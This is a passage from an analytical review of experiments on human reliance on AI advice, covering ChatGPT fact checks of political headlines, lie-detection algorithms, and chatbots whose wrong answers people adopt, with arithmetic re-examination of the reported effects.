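DeVerna and colleagues warn that the gaps are not causal, because participants decided for themselves what to open. Some simple arithmetic, which is not in their paper, supports the warning. Averaged over the 20 true headlines, belief was 1.4 points higher when participants had opened the fact check. Averaged over the 20 false ones, it was 29.2 points higher. If opening had caused these gaps, and participants opened 54% of the fact checks, the discernment of the whole optional group would have changed by

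0.54 × (1.4 − 29.2) ≈ −15 points

compared with the control group. It changed by −0.3, and the confidence interval ends at −5.5. Even at that extreme, opening could account for only a little over a third of the gap, so most of it must be a selection effect.

The same test works for false headlines alone. If opening the fact checks had caused the gap, having the button would have raised belief in false headlines by almost 16 points. In the researchers' regression, the estimated rise was 0.5 points, with a standard error of 3.0.

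Both calculations assume that the button had no effect on headlines whose fact checks stayed unopened. For the causal reading to be right, merely having the button must have improved discernment on those headlines by about 15 points, nearly as much as the human fact checks did. It is hard to see how an unopened fact check could do that.

The two-humped distribution helps explain how selection could be so strong. By the averages above, heavy users accounted for about 84% of the opened fact checks, and light users for about 90% of the unopened ones. Comparing opened with unopened fact checks therefore mostly compares heavy users with light users, and the heavy users seem to have been worse at spotting false headlines before they read any fact checks.

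It is less clear why they opened so many. The researchers suggest that some had already made up their minds and wanted to confirm their beliefs or see whether the AI was wrong. A tendency to answer "yes" to everything would not explain the pattern, because heavy users would then also have believed many more true headlines.

Selection probably does not explain the whole table, and some people who asked for ChatGPT's view were probably misled by it. Participants who opened the fact check believed the four mislabelled true headlines 16.6 points less often, but believed the other true headlines slightly more often. Belief in the same four headlines fell similarly in the forced condition, where selection played no part.

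In the sharing group, participants were between 29 and 39 points more willing to share headlines whose fact check they had opened, whatever the verdict. Yet adding the option to open fact checks barely changed the group's overall willingness to share. Apparently, people who were more inclined to share headlines were also more inclined to open fact checks. The link between opening a fact check and being willing to share the headline was stronger among participants with a favourable attitude to AI.

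### The comparison with human fact checks

The human and ChatGPT fact checks differed in accuracy and clarity, so the experiment doesn't support the conclusion that people accept corrections from humans but not from AI. The human fact checks were right about all 40 headlines. Each one opened by stating plainly whether the claim was true or false, then described the publisher as trustworthy or unreliable and added a few supporting details. ChatGPT gave a clear and correct answer for only 21 headlines.

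Nearly all of the advantage of human fact checks came from true headlines. The human fact checks confirmed all 20 of these and raised belief in them by 15.6 points. ChatGPT confirmed only three, and belief in those rose by 4.8 points, which is not significantly different from zero. Three headlines are too few to show whether people respond differently to the same answer from a human and from ChatGPT. The researchers also didn't tell participants who had written the human fact checks, so the experiment cannot measure how much people trust a human source.

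The researchers also ran the control and ChatGPT conditions in March 2023 but added the human fact checks between March and June 2024, after reviewers asked for them. They assigned people at random within each period but not across the two, so what the public learned about the stories in the meantime could have affected the comparison. An improvement of 18 points is probably too large for this to explain.

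Between 50% and 67% of participants also failed the attention check in the conditions with records. The researchers had asked them to answer "yes" to one made-up headline saying that the sky is yellow, and excluded anyone who did not. The results therefore describe fairly attentive people, and someone scrolling through a feed may take in less of a fact check.

The human fact check condition shows that the headlines and questions were sensitive enough to detect the effect of a useful fact check. ChatGPT's failure to help was therefore not because participants were unable to change their minds.

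### Keeping human and AI judgments separate

If people follow an AI's wrong answers and ignore its right ones, it might be better not to show them the answers. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on ten existing datasets, including the control and forced belief groups from the ChatGPT experiment. In their method, a person and an AI system judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if not, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer decides.

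Across the ten datasets, which range from skin cancer diagnosis to deepfake videos, the method was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than showing people the AI's advice (95% interval 3.7 to 5.3), mainly because people relied on the advice too little. When the AI was right and a person's own judgment differed, the person adopted the AI's answer only 34% of the time, while an independent second person sided with the AI 71% of the time. People who saw the advice rejected the AI's wrong answers more often, 80% of the time compared with 47% for the second person. But the AI was right in 77% of cases, so accepting its right answers mattered more.

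On the political headlines, the method beat forced exposure by 3.0 points, with an interval from −4.2 to 9.9. Most of that small advantage comes from not showing people ChatGPT's answers. Seeing the answers lowered discernment by 4.5 points, which is about 2.3 points of accuracy, so the method would do less than one point better than people judging alone. It would also need a second person for 48% of the headlines.

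The headlines are a poor test of the method, though. Berger and colleagues counted every "unsure" answer as wrong, which puts ChatGPT's accuracy at 52%. They therefore treated "unsure" answers about true headlines as "false" verdicts, and these make up 15 of ChatGPT's 19 counted errors. A sensible system would leave those headlines to people. The researchers also had to estimate how often participants accepted ChatGPT's answers by comparing the two groups, because the original experiment didn't record anyone's judgment before and after seeing an answer.

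### How accurate newer models are

GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and its poor performance on true headlines caused much of the problem. Later tests show that models have improved, but how much depends heavily on what information they can look up.

In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek more than 6,000 claims that the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had already rated. The models had to reproduce PolitiFact's rating on a six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". The researchers scored them with macro F1, which is the average of a model's scores on the six labels. A model scores well on a label if it finds the claims PolitiFact gave that label and doesn't apply the label to others. A perfect score is 1.

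Standard models without web search scored between about 0.1 and 0.3. Models that generate a chain of reasoning before answering scored only 0.06 higher on average. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50, but Google's Gemini models did worse with it and almost never cited a web page.

These scores understate how well the models judge whether a claim is broadly true. On a six-point scale, a model that picks "False" for a "Mostly False" claim earns no credit. The researchers cite an earlier test in which GPT-3, an older model, was right nearly 70% of the time when it only had to choose between true and false.

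Models did best when given summaries of PolitiFact's own articles, with GPT-4o scoring 0.90. The summaries included PolitiFact's verdict, and the right summary was among the top three search results for 96% of claims, so a model could score well by finding the verdict and repeating it. GPT-4o's success with web search has a similar explanation, since 46% of its answers linked to the PolitiFact article that rated the claim. Both results show that a model can pass on an existing human fact check, which is useful when a false claim keeps circulating. They are weak evidence of how well a model would judge a story that nobody has checked yet, and the researchers did not test breaking news.

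A test of a newer model suggests that true claims are still harder to classify correctly than false ones. In *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026), researchers had GPT-5.4 score how misleading PolitiFact claims were and chose a cut-off above which a claim counted as false. The model correctly classified 91% of false and mostly false claims, but only 66% of true and mostly true ones. For the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, the figures were 92% and 52%. Part of the imbalance reflects the researchers' choice of cut-off, since a higher one would have led the model to classify more true claims correctly but fewer false ones.

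Errors on true claims matter more on a real platform than in an experiment where half of the headlines are false. In a hypothetical feed of 950 true and 50 false political claims, a system with GPT-5.4's error rates would flag 45 of the false claims and 326 of the true ones. Only about one flag in eight would be correct, and people who followed every flag would reject a third of the true claims. The system should do better on real feeds, because PolitiFact tends to choose disputed claims, and ordinary true news is easier to recognise.

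### A newer experiment with GPT-5.1

A chatbot that reliably recognises both true and false headlines should help people more than GPT-3.5 did. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, tested such a chatbot with 705 Americans in two studies. It used GPT-5.1, searched the web, cited its sources and began every answer with "True", "False" or "Unverifiable". The researchers made a left-leaning and a right-leaning version by restricting which news sites each could search and instructing each to reflect its political outlook. They also told both to consult fact-checking sites where possible. Depending on the version and the study, the chatbot correctly labelled 85–91% of false headlines and 80–91% of true ones.

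Participants rated their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale. They then had to exchange at least one message with the chatbot about each headline before rating it again. In Study 1, everyone used both versions, on four headlines each. In Study 2, people chose one version and used it throughout. The average changes in trust were:

| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | Study 1 | Study 2 |
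|---|---|---|---|
| True | "True" | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | "False" | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True | "Unverifiable" | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False | "False" | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | "True" | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False | "Unverifiable" | −0.49 | −0.66 |

For true headlines, a wrong verdict lowered trust about as much as a correct one raised it, so people showed no sign of noticing the errors. They resisted a little more when the chatbot labelled a false headline true. But correct verdicts were much more common, so the net effect was clearly good. Even if the chatbot performed at its lowest accuracy and every answer that was not correct counted as an outright error, average trust in Study 1 would rise by about 0.55 points for true headlines and fall by about 0.60 for false ones.

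This is a much better outcome than in the ChatGPT experiment, and greater accuracy is only one possible reason. Participants had to engage with the chatbot instead of just seeing its answer on the screen, and they could ask follow-up questions. A five-point scale also picks up small shifts that would not turn a "yes" into a "no". Nobody rated the headlines twice without the chatbot, so some of the change may come from a second look, or from participants guessing what the researchers hoped to find. But a second look doesn't easily explain why trust in true headlines fell when the chatbot wrongly labelled them false.

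The "Unverifiable" verdicts lowered trust in false headlines in both studies, whereas ChatGPT's "unsure" answers had raised belief in them. The wording may explain the difference, since "Unverifiable" at the top of an answer is a warning, while readers may take a statement that something is possible as encouragement to believe it. In Study 1, the "Unverifiable" verdicts lowered trust in true headlines as much as in false ones.

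When participants in Study 2 chose a chatbot, 89% of liberals picked the left-leaning version and 64% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. The verdicts changed their trust in headlines about as much as in Study 1, where participants had to use both versions. In Study 1, trust in true headlines rose less when the headline and the chatbot were both far from a participant's own views, but politics otherwise made little difference to how far people followed the verdicts. Participants in Study 2 had to consult one of the chatbots, so the results don't show what people would do if they could ignore a chatbot this accurate.

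## A lie-detection algorithm that people could request or were shown

In the ChatGPT headline experiment, people who opened fact checks believed far more false headlines, mostly because of a selection effect. No group in that experiment asked for a fact check and failed to get one, so the results could not directly show what the askers would have believed without it. *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* (von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that included such a group. Participants judged whether strangers were lying about their plans, which people do very badly and cannot check on the spot.

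### The statements and the algorithm

The researchers asked 986 people to describe something they really planned to do in the coming days, and then to write a false description claiming someone else's plan as their own. Removing poor answers left 1,536 statements from 768 people. The researchers used these to train a classifier, a program that labelled each statement true or false without giving reasons. They tested it only on statements that were not used to train it.

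The main experiment used 510 of the statements, half of them lies, and 2,040 American judges. Each judge read one statement and decided whether it was true. Judges knew that half of all the statements were lies, and they earned £0.50 for a correct answer. They also knew that an accusation would hurt the writer, who received a £2 bonus if believed but only a 50% chance of it if accused of lying. An accusation therefore cost the writer £1 on average.

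A 2023 version of the paper, von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2023), in *Lie-detection algorithms attract few users but vastly increase accusation rates*, gives the algorithm's verdicts on the 510 statements:

| | Algorithm said "lie" | Algorithm said "truth" |
|---|---|---|
| 255 lies | 206 | 49 |
| 255 truthful statements | 120 | 135 |

The algorithm correctly classified 341 statements, or 66.9%. It caught 81% of the lies, but it also flagged 47% of the truthful statements as lies. A "lie" verdict was correct 63% of the time and a "truth" verdict 73% of the time. Judges learned from the instructions that the algorithm did better than humans on average, but not how accurate it was.

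### Accusations and accuracy in the four conditions

The researchers randomly assigned 510 judges to each of four conditions. In the baseline condition, judges worked without the algorithm and learned of it only afterwards. In the forced condition, every judge saw the algorithm's verdict. In the choice condition, judges could buy the verdict for £0.05. In the blocked condition, judges got the same offer, but the researchers turned down every request and refunded the money. Judges in the choice and blocked conditions knew beforehand that a request might fail.

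The last two columns below follow by arithmetic from the rates that von Schenk and colleagues report:

| Condition | Accuracy | Accusation rate | Lies caught (of 255) | Truthful writers accused (of 255) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 46.5% | 19.2% | 40 | 58 |
| Blocked | 48.4% | 23.1% | 55 | 63 |
| Choice | 50.8% | 31.8% | 83 | 79 |
| Forced | 56.5% | 30.4% | 94 | 61 |
| Algorithm alone | 66.9% | 63.9% | 206 | 120 |

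Judges without the algorithm did no better than chance. Judges who were automatically shown its verdicts caught more than twice as many lies and accused barely more truthful writers. Luck probably contributed to this result, since more than a third of the algorithm's "lie" verdicts were wrong, but its "truth" verdicts may also have led judges to clear some honest writers.

Accuracy was significantly above chance only in the forced condition. This is weaker evidence for forcing advice on people than it may seem, because the difference of 5.7 points between the forced and choice conditions could be due to chance (*p* is about 0.07 on the reported figures). Judges in the forced condition were also ten points less accurate than the algorithm, so they would have done better by copying its every verdict without reading the statements, which would have made them right two times in three.

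### Why the blocked condition matters

About a third of the judges asked for the verdict when they had the option, 31.4% in the choice condition and 32.2% in the blocked condition. They accused writers at these rates:

| Condition | Judges who asked | Judges who did not ask |
|---|---|---|
| Choice (askers received the verdict) | 58.1% | 19.7% |
| Blocked (askers received nothing) | 28.0% | 20.8% |

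The choice condition alone could not show what caused its 38-point gap. The verdicts may have led people to accuse, or suspicious people may have been more eager to buy one. The blocked condition separates these explanations because people who asked for a verdict there had responded to the same offer, and only chance determined whether askers received one. Askers who got the verdict accused 30 points more often than askers who did not, which is the effect of the advice on people who wanted it. Differences in who chose to ask can account for only about eight of the 38 points.

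von Schenk and colleagues conclude that people who ask are not inherently more prone to accuse. The data don't quite establish this. In the blocked condition, askers accused about seven points more often than non-askers (*p* = 0.07), and the true difference could plausibly lie anywhere between −1 and 15 points. But even at the top of that range, most of the gap would be due to the advice, unlike the gap among the headline readers.

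Judges who asked for a verdict and received it usually followed it, accusing 84.9% of the time after "lie" and 5.6% of the time after "truth". Whether this was over-reliance depends on what one counts as a loss. Following every verdict was the judges' best way to be right, because their own guesses were no better than chance. Those who asked for a verdict and received it were right 58.1% of the time, compared with 48.8% for those who asked but did not receive one. With about 160 people in each group, this difference could be due to chance.

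If askers were equally likely to accept right and wrong verdicts, they had about a 43% chance of accusing a truthful writer, compared with 23% for a baseline judge. A project page of the Max Planck Institute for Human Development describes a similar pattern in a 2022 version of the research. Among people who used the algorithm, false accusations rose by 18 points and undetected lies fell by 36 points.

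As with fact checks of headlines, a larger share of the algorithm's flags would be wrong where lies are rare. If 100 of 1,000 statements were lies, about one in six flags would be correct. People who followed the flags as readily as the participants who requested its predictions would then mostly accuse honest people.

### Did people who would not have asked ignore the verdict?

Judges in the forced condition responded much less to the same verdicts. They accused 40.2% of the time after "lie" and 13.0% after "truth". One explanation is that the forced condition mixed people who would have asked for the verdict and followed it with people who would not have asked for it and who ignored it.

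Some arithmetic shows how far this explanation can go. Suppose that 31.4% of the forced judges would have asked, and that they behaved exactly like the askers in the choice condition. Let *x* be the accusation rate of everyone else after "lie" and *y* their rate after "truth". Then

0.314 × 84.9 + 0.686*x* = 40.2, so *x* ≈ 20%

0.314 × 5.6 + 0.686*y* = 13.0, so *y* ≈ 16%.

On this assumption, people who would not have requested the algorithm's verdict made accusations about as often as judges in the baseline condition, whatever the verdict was. Von Schenk and colleagues do a rougher calculation with rounded figures and conclude that these people ignored the verdict completely. Even if the assumption holds, that conclusion is a little too strong. With samples of this size, the difference between *x* and *y* has a margin of error of about 12 points, so the verdict may have had a modest effect.

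The assumption itself is a bigger problem. Asking for advice may make people more willing to follow it. If so, the forced judges who would have asked would not have behaved like people who did ask. Someone who has just spent £0.05 on a verdict may feel foolish ignoring it. People who ask may also wait for the answer before deciding, while people shown a verdict without asking may already have decided. Von Schenk and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they suggest that a free algorithm might attract more users but lower compliance, because people would try it without committing to use its answer.

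If asking does have such an effect, the conclusion about everyone else depends heavily on its size. If would-be askers in the forced condition accused 60% of the time after a "lie" prediction instead of 85%, everyone else must have accused 31% of the time, well above the baseline. At the extreme, both groups would have accused 40% of the time, and asking would explain the whole difference between forced and requested advice.

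The experiment gives mixed evidence on whether people who would not have asked for the verdict ignore it when shown it. If they do, showing it to everyone should produce the same accusation rate as offering it for sale, and the two rates were close (30.4% and 31.8%). If asking itself makes people heed the verdict, the rates were close only because a weak effect on many people happened to equal a strong effect on few. But accuracy should also have matched if non-askers ignored the verdict, and it was 5.7 points higher when everyone was shown it. Neither comparison is precise enough to settle the question.

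The blocked condition cannot settle how non-askers respond to the advice either, because it only shows what askers do without it. An experiment could test this by recording whether each judge wants the verdict and then choosing at random who sees it, regardless of their answer. Non-askers who saw "lie" would accuse about 20% of the time if they ignore the algorithm, and considerably more often if asking made the difference. The researchers could also test whether payment matters by waiving the fee for a random half of the askers after they had agreed to pay. People who have just turned down advice may resist it more than people who never had to decide, but asking about their interest in the verdict earlier, among other questions, might reduce that problem.

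In the 2023 version of the paper, von Schenk and colleagues estimated that judges would accuse more than half of all writers if 90% of judges used the algorithm. This estimate assumes that new users would follow its verdicts as readily as the third of judges who requested it in the experiment. If people who don't request the algorithm would ignore its verdicts, showing it to them would have a much smaller effect unless they first came to want it.

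Judges who thought the algorithm outperformed the average human, or themselves, requested it more often, and those who expected many false accusations from it requested it less often. Guilt about accusing someone had no detectable link with requesting it. However, the researchers asked judges about these points after telling them whether they had guessed correctly, so some of the answers may reflect how the task had gone.

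### How reluctance to accuse leads to under-reliance

Judges in the baseline condition knew that half the statements were lies and still accused only 19% of the writers. One explanation is the communication researcher Timothy Levine's truth-default theory, which holds that people normally assume others are telling the truth and become suspicious only when something prompts them to, such as a contradiction or an obvious motive to lie. This habit is sensible in ordinary life, where most of what people say is honest, but it makes them miss lies in an experiment where half the statements are dishonest.

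Because people tend to believe statements, they usually have to change their minds to follow a "lie" verdict but not a "truth" verdict. Judges who were shown a verdict without requesting it agreed with 87% of the "truth" verdicts and 40% of the "lie" verdicts, and von Schenk and colleagues infer that people follow advice more when it does not require an accusation. But judges who received no advice believed 81% of the statements, so most of the agreement with "truth" verdicts would have occurred anyway. Compared with no advice, a "truth" verdict lowered accusations by about 6 percentage points and a "lie" verdict raised them by about 21.

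The asymmetry nearly disappears when measured by how often people switched their answer. If baseline judges would have accused 19% of the writers in either group of statements, then about a quarter of the people who would have believed the writer switched after a verdict of "lie", and about a third of those who would have accused the writer switched after a verdict of "truth", though the second figure is very imprecise. In the hotel review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, participants corrected a similar share of their wrong judgments, 30%, on the AI's advice. People may be about equally reluctant to switch from either answer, in which case their reluctance to accuse does harm because it leads most of them to start from "truth". The algorithm labeled 64% of the statements as lies, so its verdict often differed from the judges' own answer, which they usually kept. They missed 161 of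 the 255 lies, while the algorithm missed 49.

This is under-reliance if the goal is accuracy, but it is less clearly a mistake if people care about the effects of an accusation. A judge who followed a "lie" verdict had a 63% chance of being right and raised their expected earnings by about £0.13 compared with rejecting it, but the accusation cost a stranger £1 on average. Even a mild aversion to false accusations would justify holding back. With a 63% chance of being right, a judge should not accuse if they consider a false accusation more than about 1.7 times as bad as a missed lie.

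Concern for the writer's pay cannot fully explain this reluctance, because people show a similar reluctance when no such penalty applies. In *How human judgment impairs automated deception detection performance* (Kleinberg and Verschuere, 2020), 586 people rated statements about plans on a slider from certainly truthful to certainly deceptive. Some had no help. For others, the slider started at a machine-learning system's judgment, and depending on the condition, they could move it freely or by no more than 10 points. The researchers averaged about three people's ratings for each statement.

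| | Accuracy | Lies caught | Truthful statements believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 69% | 76% | 60% |
| People alone | 50% | 24% | 78% |
| People free to overrule the machine | 51% | 25% | 76% |
| People limited to 10 points | 67% | 60% | 74% |

People who could overrule the machine did almost exactly as well as people who had never seen its judgment, and both groups agreed with it 47% of the time. The 10-point limit kept accuracy high mainly by preventing people from changing the machine's judgment much. On the 180 statements where the machine was least certain, it was right 62% of the time by itself and 55% of the time after people had freely adjusted its judgment. Kleinberg and Verschuere had hoped that people would help at least with these close calls, perhaps by noticing an implausible detail that a word-counting program would miss.

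The complete lack of influence is surprising, given that forced verdicts swayed judges in the later experiment. The instructions may have contributed, because Kleinberg and Verschuere told participants to adjust the AI's judgment by moving the slider. This could easily suggest that the starting position needed correcting, whereas a plain verdict of "lie" or "truth" would not.

### Confident accusations

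Participants in these two experiments were not told how accurate the algorithm was, so their caution could have been reasonable. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which participants were told the AI's accuracy. Each of the 373 participants judged ten statements about events such as surgery or a car accident, with predictions from a fictitious AI. The AI was right 54% of the time for half of the participants and 89% of the time for the others. Its predictions and the participants' answers used the same scale, from −50 (certainly deceptive) to +50 (certainly truthful).

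Participants' ratings were on average 19 points more truthful than the AI's when it predicted deception, but only 5 points more deceptive when it predicted truth. Their ratings were closer to those of the more accurate of the two AIs but differed from both. The gap grew with the AI's confidence, especially when it predicted deception.

Loconte and colleagues interpret this as an aversion to confident predictions. The scale may explain part of the pattern. Someone might give a rating of +10 when the AI's prediction is −5 and a rating of −15 when it is −45. Their distance from the AI doubles from 15 to 30 points, yet the confident prediction persuaded them more, moving them from "probably true" to "probably a lie". Anyone who takes the AI's confidence into account but gives it less than full weight can therefore be expected to depart further from extreme predictions.

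The difference between the two kinds of prediction is harder to explain this way. When the researchers measured the size of the departures regardless of direction, confidence made no difference for predictions of truth. People's judgments kept up with the AI's rising confidence that someone was honest, but not with its rising confidence that someone was lying. Participants had no bonus at stake and were told nothing about consequences for the writers, which again suggests that people hesitate to call someone a liar even when it costs nobody any money.

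This hesitation made participants less accurate than they could have been. Loconte and colleagues scored the ratings by how likely a randomly chosen truthful statement was to be rated higher than a randomly chosen lie, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Participants with the 89% accurate AI scored 0.76, while the AI alone scored 0.90. With the 54% accurate AI, participants scored 0.57 and the AI 0.54, a difference that could be due to chance. People who thought they were better than the AI at spotting lies tended to stray further from its predictions.

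The interaction between accuracy, confidence and type of prediction deserves less weight because it was no longer significant when the researchers put back 120 participants they had excluded, mostly for failing attention checks. Everyone saw the predictions automatically, so the experiment does not show whether people who request a prediction would be just as hesitant about a confident accusation.

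### Telling people how accurate the AI is

Telling people how accurate an AI is should reduce both over-reliance and under-reliance, because they could then follow a good adviser and ignore a bad one. Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* by comparing people who knew an adviser's accuracy with people who did not. The 545 participants read five transcripts from *To Tell the Truth*, a 1950s American television show in which three contestants all claimed to be the same person. One was telling the truth, and the other two could lie. Participants guessed who was genuine, with a one-in-three chance of being right at random. They then saw an AI's guess for each transcript and could keep their own answer or switch.

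The researchers selected transcripts on which the AI had been right 20%, 40% or 60% of the time. Half the participants learned this figure before deciding.

| AI's accuracy | Switched, accuracy hidden | Switched, accuracy disclosed | Change in participants' accuracy, hidden | Change in participants' accuracy, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 14% | −5 points | +0.4 points |
| 40% | 24% | 17% | −2 points | +2 points |
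| 60% | 25% | 23% | +10 points | +10 points |

The switching rates are shares of all transcripts, including those on which the participant and the AI already agreed. When the AI's accuracy was hidden, people switched about equally often whether the AI was good or terrible. They expected it to be right about 60% of the time, so they trusted the worst adviser far too much. This significantly reduced their own accuracy, which did not happen when the AI's accuracy was disclosed.

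Telling people how accurate the best AI adviser was changed almost nothing, since it only confirmed what they already expected. But they still used its advice too little. Participants had been right on about 37% of these transcripts by themselves, and would have been right on 60% if they had accepted all of the AI's guesses. Those who knew its accuracy were right on 46%.

Overconfidence can explain this shortfall. Participants thought their own guesses had about a 60% chance of being right, on average, so an AI that was right 60% of the time seemed no better than they were. Knowing the AI's accuracy helps people decide whether to follow it only if they also have a realistic idea of their own accuracy, which they rarely do in lie detection. Reluctance to accuse cannot explain the shortfall, because every possible answer in this game calls two of the three contestants liars.

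The order of events may also have mattered, since all participants committed to an answer before seeing the AI's. Bhattacharya and colleagues cite an experiment by Serra-Garcia and Gneezy in which an algorithm flagged whether contestants on another game show were likely to cooperate or betray their partner. The flags helped people more when they appeared before the video than after it.

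## Wrong AI answers, requested or displayed automatically

In the lie-detection experiments, participants had to judge whether a statement was true even when they had no idea. Outside the laboratory, people can decline to answer, for instance by saying "I don't know". This is called judgment suspension, and it keeps people from acting on a guess. An AI system that answers every question might make people suspend judgment less often. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro tested this in five online experiments with 3,132 participants, reported in the July 2026 preprint *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*.

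### Film questions that the AI got wrong

All participants answered the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* or Asenath's pet in *Joseph: King of Dreams*. They typed their answers and could decline any question. The researchers picked details too minor for people to have written much about them online. The language model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, got the questions wrong almost every time.

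Choosing questions that the AI gets wrong helps researchers distinguish careful use of its advice from uncritical copying. When an AI system is usually right, people who weigh its answers carefully and people who copy them mostly reach the same correct answers. If they say "I don't know" less often, they may have left the question to a source that knows more. When the AI is wrong, deferring to it produces a wrong answer. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people who suspend judgment less often under these conditions cannot be sensibly delegating to a reliable tool.

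This argument goes slightly too far, because the participants didn't know that the tool was unreliable. Fok and Weld distinguish between outcomes and strategies, and following the tool may have been a reasonable strategy even though the outcomes were bad. The design does show how much people's answers depend on whether they see an AI answer, whatever its quality.

In Study 1a, participants who could ask the live model declined to answer 6% of the time, compared with 36% for participants without AI. The model failed to respond to about a tenth of the requests, so from Study 1b onwards the researchers saved three of its answers to each question and showed one at random. In Study 1b, participants with access to these answers declined 3% of the time, compared with 44% for those without.

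Two of the researchers classified the typed responses by hand. They counted blank responses and random typing as judgment suspension, so some of the suspension without AI may reflect a lack of effort instead of doubt. When the AI supplied an answer, participants who didn't want to think about the question could easily copy it.

### Advice on request and advice on display

Participants in Study 3 saw the AI's answer only if they asked for it, while participants in Study 4 saw it automatically with every question. The two studies were otherwise the same. Some participants in each could win or lose small amounts of money, and the others gave these responses (the last column follows by subtraction):

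| | Declined to answer | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 3, no AI | 31.7% | 27.8% | 40.5% |
| Study 3, AI on request | 1.7% | 10.5% | 87.8% |
| Study 4, no AI | 34.5% | 27.1% | 38.4% |
| Study 4, AI displayed automatically | 1.2% | 7.2% | 91.6% |

Wrong answers more than doubled in both studies. Somewhat less than two thirds of the increase came from questions that people would otherwise have left open, and the rest from questions they would otherwise have got right. The second group is over-reliance in the strict sense. Whether a wrong answer is worse than no answer depends on the penalty for errors, and these studies had none.

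The scoring probably exaggerates the loss of correct answers. When the researchers asked which vehicle Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*, they accepted "a car" as well as the exact answer, a blue 2008 Toyota Aygo. Someone who would have guessed "a car" but copied the AI's "Fiat 500" went from right to wrong just by being more specific. Two of the 18 saved answers, a white uniform and a green turtle, also match answers the researchers accepted. A participant who copied everything could therefore have scored about 11% on average, close to what participants with AI actually scored.

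Displaying the advice automatically seems to have made little difference. AI lowered the share of correct answers by 17.3 percentage points in Study 3 and by 19.9 in Study 4. The gap between these effects is no larger than its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. The comparison is also between two experiments, so the researchers did not randomly assign people to requested or automatic advice. But the groups without AI gave similar answers in both studies, which makes the comparison more credible.

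Any difference was also likely to be small, because participants in Study 3 requested advice on 5.3 of the six questions, or 88%, so the two groups saw nearly the same amount of advice. If an answer has the same effect whether or not a person asked for it, AI should have lowered accuracy in Study 3 by 88% of 19.9 points, or 17.5 points, and the actual drop was almost exactly that.

Almost everyone in these studies asked for advice, so the studies cannot show how people who would not have asked respond to automatic advice. In the lie-detection experiment, where a verdict cost £0.05, only about a third of the judges wanted one. Making advice optional can protect people from wrong answers only if many of them choose not to see it, and few will do so when the advice is free and they don't know the answer.

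### Confidence in the wrong answers

The 812 participants in Study 2 rated their confidence from 0 to 100 after each question, and about half could request advice from the AI. Those without AI (and without money at stake) had an average confidence of 29.6 and were right 27.6% of the time, so as a group their confidence was close to their accuracy. Those with AI had an average confidence of 75.9 and were right 10.0% of the time.

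Confidence of 75.9 is far too high for these particular answers, but it is about right for someone who believes that an AI system answers three out of four film questions correctly. Having to rate their confidence may also have encouraged people to guess, since participants without AI declined only 17% of the questions in Study 2, about half the rate in the other studies.

Capraro told IBM Think that this "looked less like integrating a second opinion and more like outsourcing the judgment altogether". He contrasted it with how people treat human advisers, usually shifting their own opinions only part of the way towards the adviser's. The film questions are a poor test of that contrast because no answer lies partway between a cat and a monkey, as one would between two estimates of a weight. The experiments also had no group with human advisers.

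In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants discuss questions about science, logic and probability in a text chat with either a language model or another person. Participants accepted the model's answer 83% of the time and the other person's 65% of the time. Greater trust in AI may explain the difference, but language models may also argue more skilfully than the average participant.

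### "Cognitive surrender" on puzzles that people can check

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. People can check answers to these puzzles by reasoning, unlike the answers about films. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents, which they can confirm by adding the prices.

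In their first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot that ran on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random, with a short explanation each time. The results were:

| | Opened the chatbot | Followed its answer after opening it | Solved the puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | – | – | 45.8% |
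| Chatbot gave the correct answer | 54.4% | 92.7% | 71.0% |
| Chatbot gave the wrong answer | 52.8% | 79.8% | 31.5% |

The figures of 92.7% and 79.8% cover only the 238 people who had the chatbot, and only the puzzles on which they opened it. The news site Futurism incorrectly reported them as results for 359 participants. Across all the puzzles for which the chatbot had a wrong answer, the people who had it followed that answer about 42% of the time (0.528 × 0.798).

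Even 42% overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people reach the same wrong answers by themselves. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure. Dividing this 14.3-point fall by the share of puzzles on which people opened the chatbot gives 27 points, assuming that an unopened chatbot has no effect. Seeing a wrong answer from the chatbot therefore led to a net loss of a correct answer in about 27% of cases. When people followed its wrong answers, they would have been wrong anyway roughly two times in three.

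Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They count every wrong AI answer that people followed as an instance, which gives a rate of 73.2% across their three experiments. Because this count is based on what people answered, not how they reached it, it includes people who already had the tempting answer in mind and people who read the chatbot's explanation carefully and found it convincing.

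The chatbot also made people more confident, although about half of its answers were wrong. Participants with access to it rated their confidence at 77.0% on average, compared with 65.3% for those who worked alone. Participants were more likely to follow its wrong answers if they trusted AI more, and less likely if they did better on a short intelligence test.

### Payment, feedback and time pressure

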